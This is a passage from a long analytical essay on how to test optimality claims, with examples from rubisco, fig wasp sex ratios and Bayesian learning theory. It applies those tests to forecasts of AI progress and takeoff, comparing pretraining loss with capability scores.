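| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

These losses mean that GPT-4o gave the correct next token a probability of about 40.5% on average (geometric mean), and o3 about 40.6%. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored 12 points below o3, so a model can have a lower loss than another and still score worse.

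Lorica attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 with nearly equal losses. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Anyone judging progress by loss alone would have concluded that OpenAI's models had stalled.

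Reinforcement learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that developers started using more reinforcement learning within a few months of models starting to write out their reasoning and use more computation on each answer. A capability score that ignores the length of the answer includes the benefit of this extra computation but not the amount used, much as eggs per female leaves out a dung fly's time.

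Epoch's comparison of metrics suggests that the omission matters. Capabilities accelerated on other measures, but an index based on the benchmark WeirdML V2 followed a single straight line. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools. Epoch suggests that the new methods may have helped less there because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions.

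The measures have since disagreed in the opposite direction. OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, while two capability indices show no matching acceleration. Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich of the evaluation organisation METR offer a possible explanation in a preliminary note, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They think models differ both in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use a long output. The indices reflect both abilities because they let models write at length, whereas loss reflects only the first. If they are right, neither measure is faulty, but estimating how fast AI could improve itself still requires finding out how much each ability contributes to research.

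According to oaoage, Anthropic plans to measure how much AI is already speeding up AI research. That would be harder to measure than a model's loss, but much closer to what a takeoff forecast is about.

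## When do constraints explain a shortfall, and when do they only protect the claim?

Every optimality model needs constraints to rule out impossible designs. Maynard Smith remarked that without them the best organism would live for ever and lay eggs at an infinite rate. But a biologist can also make any organism look optimal by ruling out every design that would do better. Parker's dung flies copulated for about 36 minutes on average, while an optimality model predicted 41. If someone added a constraint that males cannot continue past 36 minutes, the new prediction would match perfectly, but only because the constraint came from the observation. A proposal that males run out of sperm at about 36 minutes could be proved wrong, because researchers could count the sperm and check whether males with a larger supply stay longer.

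According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adaptationists treat constraints as background to any adaptive hypothesis, so if they discover a new constraint, they just need a new model. Gould and Lewontin treated constraints as rival explanations. Either position can work if the constraint is precise enough. For example, Steven Frank (1985) and Stubblefield and Seger (1990) calculated how the best sex ratio depends on the information available to parents. Different limits on what a mother can detect imply different proportions of sons, so observed sex ratios can count against a particular limit.

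Neuroscientists face the same difficulty. Horace Barlow, who measured the insect eyes in Cambridge, also proposed that sensory nerves represent an animal's natural surroundings efficiently, perhaps with as few impulses as possible. Decades later he decided he had overemphasised compression and that redundancy was useful too. Kim (2022), in *Evolution as Explanation*, accepts the revision but objects that Barlow credited natural selection both times. If selection explains both a code that saves impulses and a redundant one, neither finding is evidence for it. Kim adds that historical explanations are equally hard to refute, because everything has some history. A critic who blames "constraints" or "chance" without saying which has a theory that is no better.

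### Kinds of constraint

In 1985 Maynard Smith and several colleagues defined a developmental constraint as a bias in, or limit on, the variants a species produces, caused by how its members develop. Ron Amundson later pointed out that biologists were using "constraint" for two things. With a constraint on form, the developmental system cannot produce the variant. No mammal is born with wheels, for example, so selection cannot favour them. With a constraint on adaptation, the variant could arise, but the steps towards it would lower fitness, so selection keeps the population at its local optimum.

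*The fitness landscape of a form II rubisco in a photosynthetic bacterium* (Hoffmann, Knave and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of the second problem in a bacterial enzyme. Three mutations together made the host cells grow more slowly, and so did a fourth mutation on its own, but all four together made them grow faster. A population that first acquired either the three or the fourth would tend to lose them, but an engineer can introduce all four at once.

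Some constraints are temporary. Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman distinguished short-term evolution, in which selection works with a fixed set of genotypes, from long-term evolution, in which mutations keep adding new ones. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell variant gives some protection from malaria, but two copies cause severe anaemia. A population can't consist entirely of people with one copy, because on average a quarter of two carriers' children inherit two copies and a quarter inherit none. That shortfall could last until a mutation protected against malaria without causing anaemia. A biologist who explains a shortfall by the available genotypes should therefore say how long the population has had to acquire better ones.

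The answer also depends on which alternatives one considers. Jon Wilkins and Peter Godfrey-Smith argued that an organism may be at or near a fitness peak when biologists compare it with slight variants of itself. When they compare it with every form they can describe, most of those forms don't exist in nature, and constraints often explain why. A claim of optimality can therefore be true among slight variants but false across the wider range of forms, and a forecast needs the wider comparison.

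Roger Sansom proposed measuring what a constraint contributes by comparing lineages that have it with lineages that don't. If their traits differ and everything else is equal, the constraint made a difference. Everything else is rarely equal, but the comparison at least gives evidence independent of the shortfall that led someone to propose the constraint.

### Rubisco

Biologists have argued for twenty years about a proposed constraint on the enzyme rubisco. Rubisco attaches carbon dioxide to a sugar, and nearly all the carbon in living things enters through this reaction. A typical plant rubisco fixes about three molecules of carbon dioxide a second at each active site. *Rubisco is slow across the tree of life* (de Pins, Malbranke and colleagues, 2025) gives a median of about 79 reactions a second for the enzymes of central carbohydrate metabolism. Rubisco also reacts with oxygen, which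 uses up energy and releases carbon the plant has already fixed.

In 2006 Guillaume Tcherkez, Graham Farquhar and John Andrews argued that all versions of rubisco may be nearly perfectly optimised despite being slow. Carbon dioxide and oxygen are small molecules with few features that an enzyme could use to tell them apart. In their account, rubisco favours carbon dioxide by holding tightly to the intermediate that forms when carbon dioxide reacts with the sugar. A tighter hold makes the enzyme more specific, but it also slows the next step, in which the intermediate splits. Rubisco would then be slow because a faster version would react with too much oxygen. This constraint comes from chemistry, and it also predicts that, across species, faster versions of the enzyme should be less specific.

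The correlations behind this view came from about 20 organisms. In 2019, Avi Flamholz and colleagues assembled data from about 300 and found that speed and specificity shared only 31.4% of their variation. According to *Red Rubiscos and opportunities for engineering green plants*, the study showed that this trade-off was weaker than earlier reports had suggested, but that other trade-offs remained and the enzymes varied very little.

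Even with the larger dataset, the analysis counted every species as an independent observation. Suppose one ancestral plant had a fast, unspecific rubisco and another had a slow, specific one, and each left 50 descendant species that kept the ancestral enzyme. A graph of the 100 species would show a strong correlation even though it contained only two different enzymes. *Rubisco Adaptation Is More Limited by Phylogenetic Constraint Than by Catalytic Trade-off* (Bouvier, Emms and colleagues, 2021) allowed for this by estimating the family tree of 137 flowering plants and repeating the analysis with a method that accounts for the similarity between related species. The table gives the percentage of variation that each pair of properties shares. An enzyme has high affinity for a gas when it needs only a low concentration of that gas to reach half its top speed.

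| Pair of properties | Flamholz's wider dataset | 137 flowering plants | The same plants, corrected for ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity and speed | 31.4 | 9.8 | 8.1 |
| Specificity and affinity for carbon dioxide | 43.6 | 9.9 | 6.2 |
| Speed and affinity for carbon dioxide | 23.0 | 34.2 | 30.9 |
| Affinity for carbon dioxide and affinity for oxygen | 31.4 | 20.9 | 8.7 |

Most of the fall in the first two rows happened when the researchers restricted the sample to flowering plants, before they corrected for ancestry. A narrower range of enzymes usually weakens a correlation, so this part of the fall is poor evidence against the trade-off. But Bouvier and colleagues also corrected for ancestry in a wider set of 181 photosynthetic organisms, and the links between specificity and the other properties were marginal or absent there too. The trade-off between speed and affinity for carbon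 dioxide survived in both sets.

They also calculated that in the wider set the family tree accounted for 56.1% of the variation, and all the trade-offs combined for 8.0%. They concluded that "phylogenetic constraint" had limited the enzyme more than chemistry had. But that category is very broad. It includes drift and a shortage of useful mutations, which would keep an enzyme below its optimum, and also stabilising selection, which could keep it at an optimum. Tcherkez and Farquhar (2021), in *Rubisco catalytic adaptation is mostly driven by photosynthetic conditions*, dispute the calculation and argue that the enzyme has adapted partly to the conditions in which different plants photosynthesise.

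C4 plants, which include maize, provide some evidence for a trade-off between rubisco's speed and its specificity and affinity for carbon dioxide. These plants concentrate carbon dioxide around the enzyme, so specificity and affinity matter less. In Bouvier's data, rubisco averaged 4.2 reactions a second in 21 C4 species and 3.2 in 107 species with the more common C3 photosynthesis. The C4 enzymes were also less specific and had a lower affinity for carbon dioxide, as expected from a trade-off, and the differences remained after correcting for ancestry.

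Diatoms, a group of single-celled algae, come closer to the comparison that Sansom proposed. *Large variation in the Rubisco kinetics of diatoms* reports that rubisco's speed and affinity for carbon dioxide were correlated across plants and other algae, with an r² (shared variation) of 0.36. Adding diatoms lowered the r² to 0.013, perhaps because their enzyme works somewhat differently. The trade-off may still constrain plants, but it doesn't seem to constrain every possible rubisco.

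In the largest survey, de Pins and colleagues screened about 500 versions of rubisco, mostly from bacteria and archaea. They found no natural one that exceeded about 30 reactions a second, which is more evidence of some limit. They think rubisco has probably reached the Pareto frontier, but they measured only its speed, and a claim about the frontier requires measurements of the other properties too. A survey of natural enzymes also can't distinguish a chemical limit from slow evolution.

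Some evidence suggests that rubisco has evolved slowly. Bouvier, Emms and Kelly (2024), in *Rubisco is evolving for improved catalytic efficiency and CO2 assimilation in plants*, found that rubisco's large subunit had changed more slowly than about 98% of proteins in the same species. In flowering plants, one of its amino acids changed every 7.2 million years, and the enzyme's efficiency (its speed relative to the carbon dioxide it needs) rose by about 1% each time. This trend explains less than 4% of the variation in efficiency among living species, so it is weak evidence that the enzyme is still improving.

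Engineering provides a more direct test. McDonald, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning–assisted directed evolution of plant Rubisco*, used a model of protein structure to choose 49 positions in the tobacco enzyme. They made about 400 variants and grew them in bacteria that needed a working rubisco to survive. Replacing one amino acid made the enzyme 29% faster and 43% more efficient in air, with no significant change in specificity. The replacement is generally found only in distant relatives such as diatoms. The tobacco enzyme is therefore not on the Pareto frontier for these three measures. Its efficiency is 117 in the units they use, while the best natural enzyme from a C3 plant reaches 251. The best possible efficiency is therefore at least 2.1 times that of the tobacco enzyme, though the two figures come from different studies.

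Selection could have missed a second variant, which was 15% more efficient, because producing it requires changing two letters of one three-letter DNA codon, from GCT to CGT. Mutations usually change one letter at a time, so a plant would first have to make an enzyme with proline or glycine at that position. If both of these intermediate enzymes work badly, the need to pass through one of them is a constraint on adaptation.

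A defender of near-perfect optimisation could reply that the improved enzymes have hidden drawbacks. McDonald and colleagues suggest that the changes might reduce the amount of rubisco in a leaf or hinder its activation. Using these drawbacks to defend the 2006 claim would mean adding constraints after a prediction had failed, but researchers could test for the drawbacks by growing plants that permanently carry the new genes.

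### The evolutionary optimality challenge

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg proposed a question for judging whether a medical or genetic enhancement of humans is likely to work: if the change would be an improvement, why haven't humans already evolved it? They called this the evolutionary optimality challenge and described three kinds of satisfactory answer.

- **Changed trade-offs.** The old costs and benefits no longer apply. Extra muscle or brain tissue was expensive when food was scarce, for example, but many people can now easily afford the calories.
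- **Different values.** Selection favours reproduction, and people want other things. Contraception is useful to many people, but selection would not have produced it for their benefit.
- **Limits on what evolution could reach.** The design may need materials or intermediate forms that organisms cannot produce, or evolution may not have had enough time.

If none of these answers applies, Bostrom and Sandberg think we should suspect a hidden drawback. For rubisco, all three might apply. The air contains about 420 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with 280 before industrialisation, so the best compromise between speed and specificity may have moved. Farmers want a large harvest, while selection favours plants that outreproduce their neighbours. Evolution may also be unable to produce a useful double mutation.

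Bostrom and Sandberg were writing about people, but their reasoning applies at least as well to machines. Each answer rests on a difference between the conditions that shaped an organism and those in which someone now wants to improve on it, and these differences are larger for a computer than for a modified human. The six constraints below all restrict brains.

| Constraint | How it restricts a brain | Does it bind a machine? |
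|---|---|---|
| Energy supply | The animal has to find enough food | Much less. Owners can buy more electricity, within the limits of cost, cooling and the grid |
| Skull size | A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis | No. A system can fill many buildings |
| Genome size | About three billion DNA letters carry the inherited instructions | No. Developers can copy every learned weight |
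| Slow signals | Nerve impulses travel at roughly 1 to 100 metres a second | No. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 million metres a second |
| Local learning rules | A synapse (a connection between neurons) can respond only to signals that reach it | No. Training can calculate how each weight affects the final error |
| Lifespan | One person has decades to learn, and nobody inherits the resulting synapses | No. Many copies can learn in parallel and pool the results, though physical experiments still take time |

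Skull size and signal speed are related, because signals take longer to cross a larger brain. An impulse moving at 10 metres a second takes 15 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. In that time, a signal in optical fibre travels 3,000 kilometres. A machine could therefore span a continent with delays no longer than a brain's, although moving enough data over that distance might be difficult.

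The genome is far too small to specify what an adult has learned. Its three billion letters, at two bits each, hold about 750 megabytes. If a brain has 100 trillion synapses, a commonly used estimate, that is about one bit for every 17,000 synapses. The genome can specify how to build a brain and how its synapses should change, but each child has to learn most of the details again. Developers, by contrast, can train a network once and copy it as many times as they like.

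How much local learning rules limit the brain's performance is much less certain. Neuroscientists don't agree on how a brain could work out each synapse's effect on the final error, but if local rules approximate that calculation, a machine gains little by avoiding them. Showing that machines are free of a constraint therefore doesn't show how much it limited the brain.

Evolution may also have left small flaws that no physical constraint required. Kim compares the strength of selection with the strength of drift by multiplying the effective population size, Nₑ, by the fitness cost of the worse variant, s. Nₑ is the size of an idealised population in which drift would be equally strong. When the product is well below one, drift matters more than selection. Geneticists often put Nₑ at about 10,000 for ancestral humans. A flaw in the brain's wiring that reduced fitness by one part in 100,000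 would then give a product of 0.1, and selection could not reliably remove it.

Values differ as well. Selection favoured brains that helped their owners survive and raise children, and AI research contributed nothing to either. Even a brain that was perfect for its evolutionary purpose could be a poor design for writing training code.

Even if the brain is optimal among the designs available to evolution, a forecaster can't conclude that engineers will struggle to beat it, because their designs may not face the same constraints. Physical laws constrain both brains and machines, so an argument that the brain is near a physical limit, such as Cannell's argument about energy, can carry over to machines, while limits due to the size of the pelvis or inherited DNA do not.

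Evidence that evolution was constrained doesn't show that its designs are easy to beat. Engineers have some options that evolution lacked, but they cannot yet build everything that cells can, such as tissue that grows and repairs itself. The gains from removing a constraint also vary enormously. Optical fibre carries signals about a million times faster than the fastest nerves, while the best new tobacco rubisco is only about 45% more efficient. Forecasters have made numerical guesses at how much a learning system would gain from escaping the brain's constraints, but the constraints overlap, so multiplying the separate gains could count the same improvement twice.

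## What evidence could show that an optimality claim is false?

Gould and Lewontin complained that when one adaptive story failed, adaptationists tried another, so no result could count against them. In 1994, Orzack and Sober proposed a test that could show an optimality claim to be false. The test applies to one trait in one population at a time.

### Three claims about selection

A biologist who says that selection explains a trait could mean any of three things:

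- Selection played some role in the trait's evolution.
- Selection was an important cause of the trait's evolution.
- Selection is enough to explain the trait, and the trait is locally optimal.

Orzack and Sober list these claims in order of strength. When drift is much stronger than selection, only the first claim is true, and a biologist who ignored selection would predict the outcome just as well. When the two are about equally strong, selection is important, but the biologist has to consider drift too. Selection alone can be enough to predict the outcome only when it is much stronger than drift. Even then, genetics may keep the best variant from taking over, as it does with the sickle-cell variant.

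Even the eye, which both sides attribute to selection, may not satisfy the third claim. Sober (1996) points out in *Evolution and Optimality* that some of the eye's features could be optimal while others are not.

### The two-part test

To test for local optimality, a biologist starts with a censored model, which includes selection but leaves out drift, mutation, migration and genetic constraints. An uncensored model adds some of these. Selection is a sufficient explanation if adding the other causes would not significantly improve the predictions. Even a censored model needs some constraints. Many sex-ratio models, for example, assume that all mothers lay the same number of eggs and vary only the proportion of sons.

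The first part of the test checks whether the model's numerical predictions match the observations. A biologist might calculate a 95% confidence interval for the average (roughly, the range of values that the data support) and see whether it includes the prediction. Biologists need to decide in advance what would count as a failure, because people can look at the same results and disagree. Orzack and Sober give the example of Werren's data on the wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*. Randy Thornhill and John Alcock wrote that the data met the predictions with "incredible precision". Robert Trivers also called the fit close, but his graph left out some of the points that deviated most. Egbert Leigh, however, saw "a great deal of scatter".

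The choice of statistical test can also affect whether an optimality claim is rejected. Hamilton's formula predicts no sons for a lone mother, so under a standard goodness-of-fit test, which divides by the expected number, a single son makes the error infinite. With the same data, the formula could pass a test that measures only how strongly the predicted and observed sex ratios correlate.

The second part is to measure individuals repeatedly and see whether they all fit the prediction equally well. Suppose a wasp does best if she digs her own nest 60% of the time and enters another female's nest 40% of the time. A population could match these figures because every female digs 60% of the time, or because 60% of females always dig and 40% never do. If the females specialise, selection may explain the average, but no individual follows the best strategy. Unlike Orzack and Sober, Godfrey-Smith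 would not count a stable mixture of specialists against empirical adaptationism, because selection could have produced the mixture.

| Do the model's predictions fit? | Do individuals fit equally well? | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers match | Yes | Selection is enough, and the trait is locally optimal |
| The numbers match on average | No, or nobody checked | Selection was important |
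| Only the direction matches | Yes or no | Selection was important |
| Neither the numbers nor the direction match | Yes or no | Selection may have played some role |

Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of studies and found only two sets that included both parts of the test. In one, Jane Brockmann, Richard Dawkins and Alan Grafen studied the choice between digging and entering in the digger wasp *Sphex ichneumoneus*. In New Hampshire, the mix of behaviours matched their model, and the females did not differ significantly from one another, so Orzack and Sober considered it reasonable to call the behaviour optimal. The model failed for a population in Michigan.

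The New Hampshire result is weaker than it looks, because a female typically makes only about 12 of these decisions in her life. With so few observations, a female who digs 60% of the time would be hard to distinguish from one who digs 80% of the time. Orzack and Sober warn that too little data makes individuals look more alike than they are.

The other set of studies covered 12 strains of *Nasonia*. The researchers compared the sex ratios females produced in different situations with the predicted ratios. A perfect match would give a rank correlation of 1, and a strain passed if its 95% confidence interval included 0.95. No strain passed, and the strains differed significantly in how well they fitted the predictions. Most did change their sex ratios in the predicted direction, so Orzack and Sober concluded that selection was important but that the evidence did not support optimality.

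### Why the right direction is not enough

Most of the other studies compared only the direction of a trend with a population average. Fig wasps show how little that can establish.

Biologists call a female wasp that enters a fig to lay her eggs a foundress. Her offspring mate inside the fig, so Hamilton's model applies. Inbreeding also makes a mother more closely related to her daughters than to her sons, which favours daughters further. If n foundresses lay equal numbers of eggs and F measures inbreeding from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), the best proportion of sons is

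(n − 1)/2n × (1 + F)/(1 + 2F).

A lone foundress needs enough sons to chew an exit from the fig as well as to mate with her daughters.

The predicted direction of change is right in almost all data sets. *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* (Greeff and Kjellberg, 2022) reports that the proportion of sons fell in only two of 33 data sets when a second foundress was present. The predicted proportions fit the data less well. In the table, the predictions for two and three foundresses assume that F is 0.2, while the last column compares each species with its own prediction.

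| Foundresses | Best proportion of sons | What researchers observed |
|---|---|---|
| One | Just enough, perhaps 4% judging by large clutches | An average of 12% across 39 species |
| Two | 21.4% | 1.5 percentage points too low on average, and too low in 16 of 24 species |
| Three | 28.6% | 4.3 percentage points too low on average, and too low in 17 of 20 species |

In *Hierarchical selection theory and sex ratios. II*, Frank (1985) found strong support for the predicted trend but consistently fewer males than predicted. According to Millstein's review of *Adaptationism and Optimality*, Edward Herre, Carlos Machado and Stuart West similarly found in 2001 that fig wasps support the theory qualitatively but seldom quantitatively.

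A much simpler behaviour could produce the same trend. Foundresses usually lay most of their sons first. Suppose a fig has room for 100 eggs, and every foundress lays 12 sons followed only by daughters. A lone foundress has 12% sons. Two foundresses who lay 50 eggs each have 24% sons, and three sharing the fig have about 36%. The proportion rises even though no foundress responds to the others. This would match Hamilton's model if we checked only the direction of the trend, but the figure for three foundresses is well above the predicted 28.6%.

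Experiments suggest that this happens in real figs. *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps* reports that in five species, 66–70% of the offspring were male when researchers killed the foundresses after an hour of laying, but only 14–21% were when the foundresses lived out their natural lives. Crowding reduces the number of daughters, but it cannot be the whole explanation in every species, because Greeff and Kjellberg describe 13 species in which the number of sons per foundress also rises. In two species, a foundress had more sons when researchers put her with other foundresses than she would have had alone, even though they allowed only her to produce offspring.

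Even a poor numerical fit does not show that an optimality claim is false, because the model's other assumptions may be wrong. The theory predicts the proportion of male eggs, but researchers usually count adults. In one species, about 23% of male larvae die, compared with less than 7% of females. Suppose a foundress lays 210 eggs, 45 of them male, which is the best proportion for two foundresses in the table. If 23% of her sons and 7% of her daughters die, sons will make up 18.4% of the surviving adults instead of 21.4%, and she will seem to have laid too few male eggs. In another species, more females than males die, so male deaths cannot explain every shortfall of sons. Herre, Machado and West therefore wanted biologists to test a model's assumptions as well as its predictions.

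A statistically clear departure from the optimum can also have very little effect on fitness. Greeff and Kjellberg calculate that when the other foundress has the best proportion of sons, a foundress who lays 42 sons instead of 45 still has about 99.9% of the best possible fitness. Her proportion of sons is 1.4 percentage points too low, which is close to the average shortfall for two foundresses. By comparison, in a population where everyone else has equal numbers of sons and daughters, a lone foundress gains about 80% in fitness by having only 10% sons. Selection may therefore have achieved most of the possible gain without producing the exact optimal ratio.

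Greeff and Newman (2010) compared two models of how females of one fig wasp species set the sex ratio of their offspring. A model in which a female responds to both her own clutch size and the other female's explained the data 36 times better than one in which she responds only to her own. Large clutches still had fewer males than the better model predicted, which typically reduced fitness by about 1%. The wasps are therefore not exactly optimal, but on this estimate they are typically within a factor of about 1.01 of the best.

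### Objections to the test

In 1996, Robert Brandon and Mark Rausher objected to using optimality models at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argued that the claim that a trait is locally optimal is separate from the claim that selection is important, and that optimality models conflict with universal facts of biology. For example, real populations are always finite, so drift always has some effect.

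Sober answers the general complaint that optimality models are unrealistic by comparing a feather with a bowling ball. Air resistance acts on both, but we can predict the bowling ball's fall quite well without it. Likewise, an optimality model needs only to predict nearly the same result as a fully realistic one. This seems right, but the distinction that Brandon and Rausher drew remains. Even Orzack and Sober accept that selection can be the only force acting on a trait that has no optimum. Forecasters want to know how close a system is to the best, so a test of optimality at least addresses the right claim for them.

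Brandon and Rausher also thought the test was biased. If a model that includes only selection fits the data, the test favors selection, even though a model that includes only drift might fit equally well. Orzack and Sober say that biologists need more evidence when rival explanations fit equally well, and they cite a case in which selection and neutral evolution predict the same distribution. But Godfrey-Smith points out that their main statement of the test omits this requirement, and he thinks Brandon and Rausher are right about the problem.

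The two models in the test also differ in complexity, which makes their fits harder to compare. Sober represents the selection-only model as y = ax and the richer model as y = bx + cw + dz, where w and z stand for other causes. Researchers choose a, b, c and d to fit the data. The richer model can always fit at least as well, because setting c and d to zero turns it into the simpler one. With only three observations, it can usually fit all of them exactly, even if the other causes had no effect. Sober therefore proposes rejecting the simpler model only if the richer one fits significantly better.

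Godfrey-Smith would also compare models of similar complexity. A biologist could build a detailed model of selection, a detailed model of drift, and a mixture of the two, all with the same number of adjustable parameters, and see which predicts best. This also addresses the charge of bias, because fitting the data well would no longer be enough to favor selection.

Orzack and Sober hoped to test adaptationism as a whole by collecting 40 or 50 proper studies. If 45 out of 50 traits turned out to be locally optimal, they would consider adaptationism correct. In *Empirical adaptationism revisited*, Zhang (2022) argues that this total would mean very little. Bacteria in a laboratory evolved the ability to feed on citrate within about 15 years, while the coelacanth, a deep-sea fish, may have been adapting its eyes to dim light for 200 million years, yet each trait would count once. Biologists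 also have no list of traits from which to draw a representative sample, and they don't agree on whether the eyes of different species are one trait or many.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the choice of cases as a problem researchers can solve. It notes that biologists already accept broad conclusions, such as the near universality of the genetic code, without anything like a representative sample. Their willingness to generalise does not show that a count of 50 traits would be sound. Zhang also doubts that anyone needs the count, since it would not explain why any particular trait evolved. Nobody had carried out the count in the 28 years after Orzack and Sober proposed it.

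Zhang's argument does not rule out tests of individual models. Brandon and Rausher suggested starting each test from a time when all the competing variants existed, and Zhang accepts this for a single trait. A forecaster should be equally wary of a claim that "most learning systems are near optimal", because nobody has a list of learning systems to sample either.

### Four questions for a forecast

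Each of the four test questions guards against an error that came up in these disputes and has nothing to do with genes.

1. Was the currency fixed in advance? People disagreed about Werren's data because they had no agreed standard for a good fit. Forecasters who choose a measure after seeing the results have even more freedom, so they should choose both the currency and the factor k beforehand.
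2. Do the constraints hold for the system being forecast? Orzack and Sober compare animals only with realistic variants from the same population, so the absence of flying elephants does not count against elephants. Engineers can change far more than that. Forecasters therefore have to check the assumptions, as Herre, Machado and West recommended, and also ask whether future developers will face the same constraints.
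3. What rival hypothesis predicts something different? Hamilton's model and males-first laying both predict more sons when foundresses share a fig. Only an observation on which they disagree, such as the number of sons per foundress, can help us choose between them.
4. Is the fit quantitative and uniform across cases? For AI, the cases are tasks, types of data and sizes of model instead of individual animals. Forecasters also need an estimate of k, because statistical significance depends on the amount of data. If fig wasps have 19.9% sons and the best proportion is 21.4%, a simple random sample of 100 offspring has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and the wasps pass. With 10,000 offspring, the margin is about 0.8 points, and the same wasps fail.

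An invented claim shows what failing answers look like. Suppose a company says that its method of training language models needs at most 1.5 times as much computation as the best possible method. Its engineers tried 200 changes and recorded how much the best one reduced the computation needed to reach a given pretraining loss on four types of text. The reductions were 1.1-fold for both English prose and other languages, 1.2-fold for code and 2.6-fold for mathematics, which average 1.5-fold. A forecaster concludes that at most log₁₀(1.5), or about 0.18 OOMs, of improvement remain.

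The company did not fix its currency in advance. Its engineers first measured the computation needed to reach a given score on a programming test, and one change reduced it fourfold. They then switched to pretraining loss on code, and by that measure the same change reduced the computation needed only 1.2-fold. Separate evidence that loss is a better guide to research ability could justify the switch, but the company has none.

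The constraints don't carry over either. All 200 changes kept the same basic network design, because the company wanted to reuse its existing software. AI systems that do research during a takeoff could rewrite that software.

A rival hypothesis is that the method is a local optimum and much better methods exist further away. This also predicts that small changes will achieve little, so the 200 trials can't distinguish it from the company's claim. The engineers could try some very different designs. If one performed much better, it would refute the company's claim, though a few failures would be only weak evidence for it.

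Finally, the average hides the result for mathematics, where the engineers found a method that uses 2.6 times less computation. Comparing a method with known alternatives can only set a minimum for k, because nobody knows what the untried alternatives would achieve. To show that k is at most 1.5, the company would need to calculate a limit that applies to every possible method, as researchers did for the fly's neuron from the noise in its receptor cells. The trials show that at least 0.41 OOMs of improvement remain for mathematics, but they set no upper limit for any of the four types of text.

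## Do brains and language models learn as well as theory allows?

The standard statistical model of optimal learning from uncertain evidence is a Bayesian learner. It starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible state of the world, and updates it by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. A loss function specifies how bad each mistake would be, and the learner chooses the option with the lowest expected loss. If the prior matches the real frequencies, no other learner does better on average.

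Psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers have all claimed that the systems they study come close to this ideal. Almost any system does under some choice of prior, loss and tasks, so these claims need to specify all three.

### Optimal for some prior

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald compared decision rules without assuming a prior. A decision rule specifies what to do after each possible observation. Its risk in a given state of the world is the average loss from using it in that state. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one.

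Wald's complete class theorem shows that if there are finitely many states and people may choose between rules at random, every rule that no other rule dominates has the lowest expected loss for some prior. With infinitely many states, and under some further conditions, an undominated rule is either optimal for some prior or a limit of rules that are.

With two states, we can see why on a graph. Each rule is a point, with its risk in state 1 (R₁) on one axis and its risk in state 2 (R₂) on the other. Because we can choose between rules at random, the points form a region without dents. An undominated rule lies on the lower-left edge, where a straight line can touch the region without cutting through it. If the equation of that line is pR₁ + (1 − p)R₂ = c, the rule is optimal for someone who thinks state 1 has probability p.

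The loss is just as flexible as the prior. Suppose a mouse hears a rustle that could be a fox or the wind. Let p be its prior probability of a fox, M the loss from ignoring a fox, and F the loss from fleeing the wind. If a fox is r times as likely as the wind to make that particular sound, the mouse should flee when

r > (1 − p)F / pM.

| | Prior probability of a fox | Loss from ignoring a fox | Loss from fleeing the wind | Flee when r is above |
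|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Pair B | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A mouse with either pair would react the same way to every possible sound, so no record of its escapes could show which pair is right. A biologist would need outside evidence, such as a count showing that foxes cause 10% of the rustles.

Even a mouse that ignores what it hears can be optimal for some prior. For example, always fleeing is optimal if the prior probability of a fox is 1.

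### Optimal in some environment

AI theorists found a similar problem with the Pareto frontier. AIXI is a theoretical agent that uses Bayesian reasoning over every environment a computer program could simulate. No real computer could run it. A policy is a rule for choosing an action after any history. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Marcus Hutter proved that no other policy does at least as well as this kind of agent in every environment and better in at least one. He considered this a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal.

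Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For policy B to dominate policy A, the two must differ somewhere, so there must be a history after which they choose different actions. Consider an environment that reproduces this history, then gives the maximum reward forever if the agent takes A's action and nothing forever if it doesn't. A does better than B there, so B doesn't dominate A. The environment is computable because a program needs to store only a finite history and one action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to a narrower class of computable environments.

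The invented machine C in the first section was off the frontier because B was faster and more economical. Adding a third measure on which C was best would put C on the frontier too. Treating every computable environment as a separate measure puts every policy on the frontier, including one that does nothing.

One response is to average an agent's rewards over all environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. The theorists Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed a measure of intelligence like this. They measured an environment's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that simulates it, but that length depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy, we can choose a language that brings its score as close as we like to the maximum.

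The choice of prior can also make AIXI itself perform badly. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic prior", which gives a high probability to an environment where any departure from a chosen policy brings zero reward forever. As long as the policy brings a reasonable reward, the agent never departs from it, so it never learns that the penalty doesn't exist. In a game of predicting binary digits, such an agent could get only a third of them right, while random guessing would get half.

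Optimality can become meaningful again if we specify a narrower class of tasks. Leike and Hutter point to environments in which an agent can always recover from its mistakes. In those environments, the performance of a Bayes-optimal agent approaches the best possible if the agent plans far enough ahead.

### The dispute over Bayesian minds

Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis brought this kind of criticism to psychology and neuroscience in 2012. They argued that Bayesian modellers could adjust priors, losses and assumptions about the evidence until almost any behaviour looked optimal, and called the results "just-so stories". They added that Bayesian models rarely predicted behaviour better than simpler alternatives. Neuroscientists had shown how groups of neurons could perform Bayesian calculations, but Bowers and Davis saw little evidence that real neurons did so.

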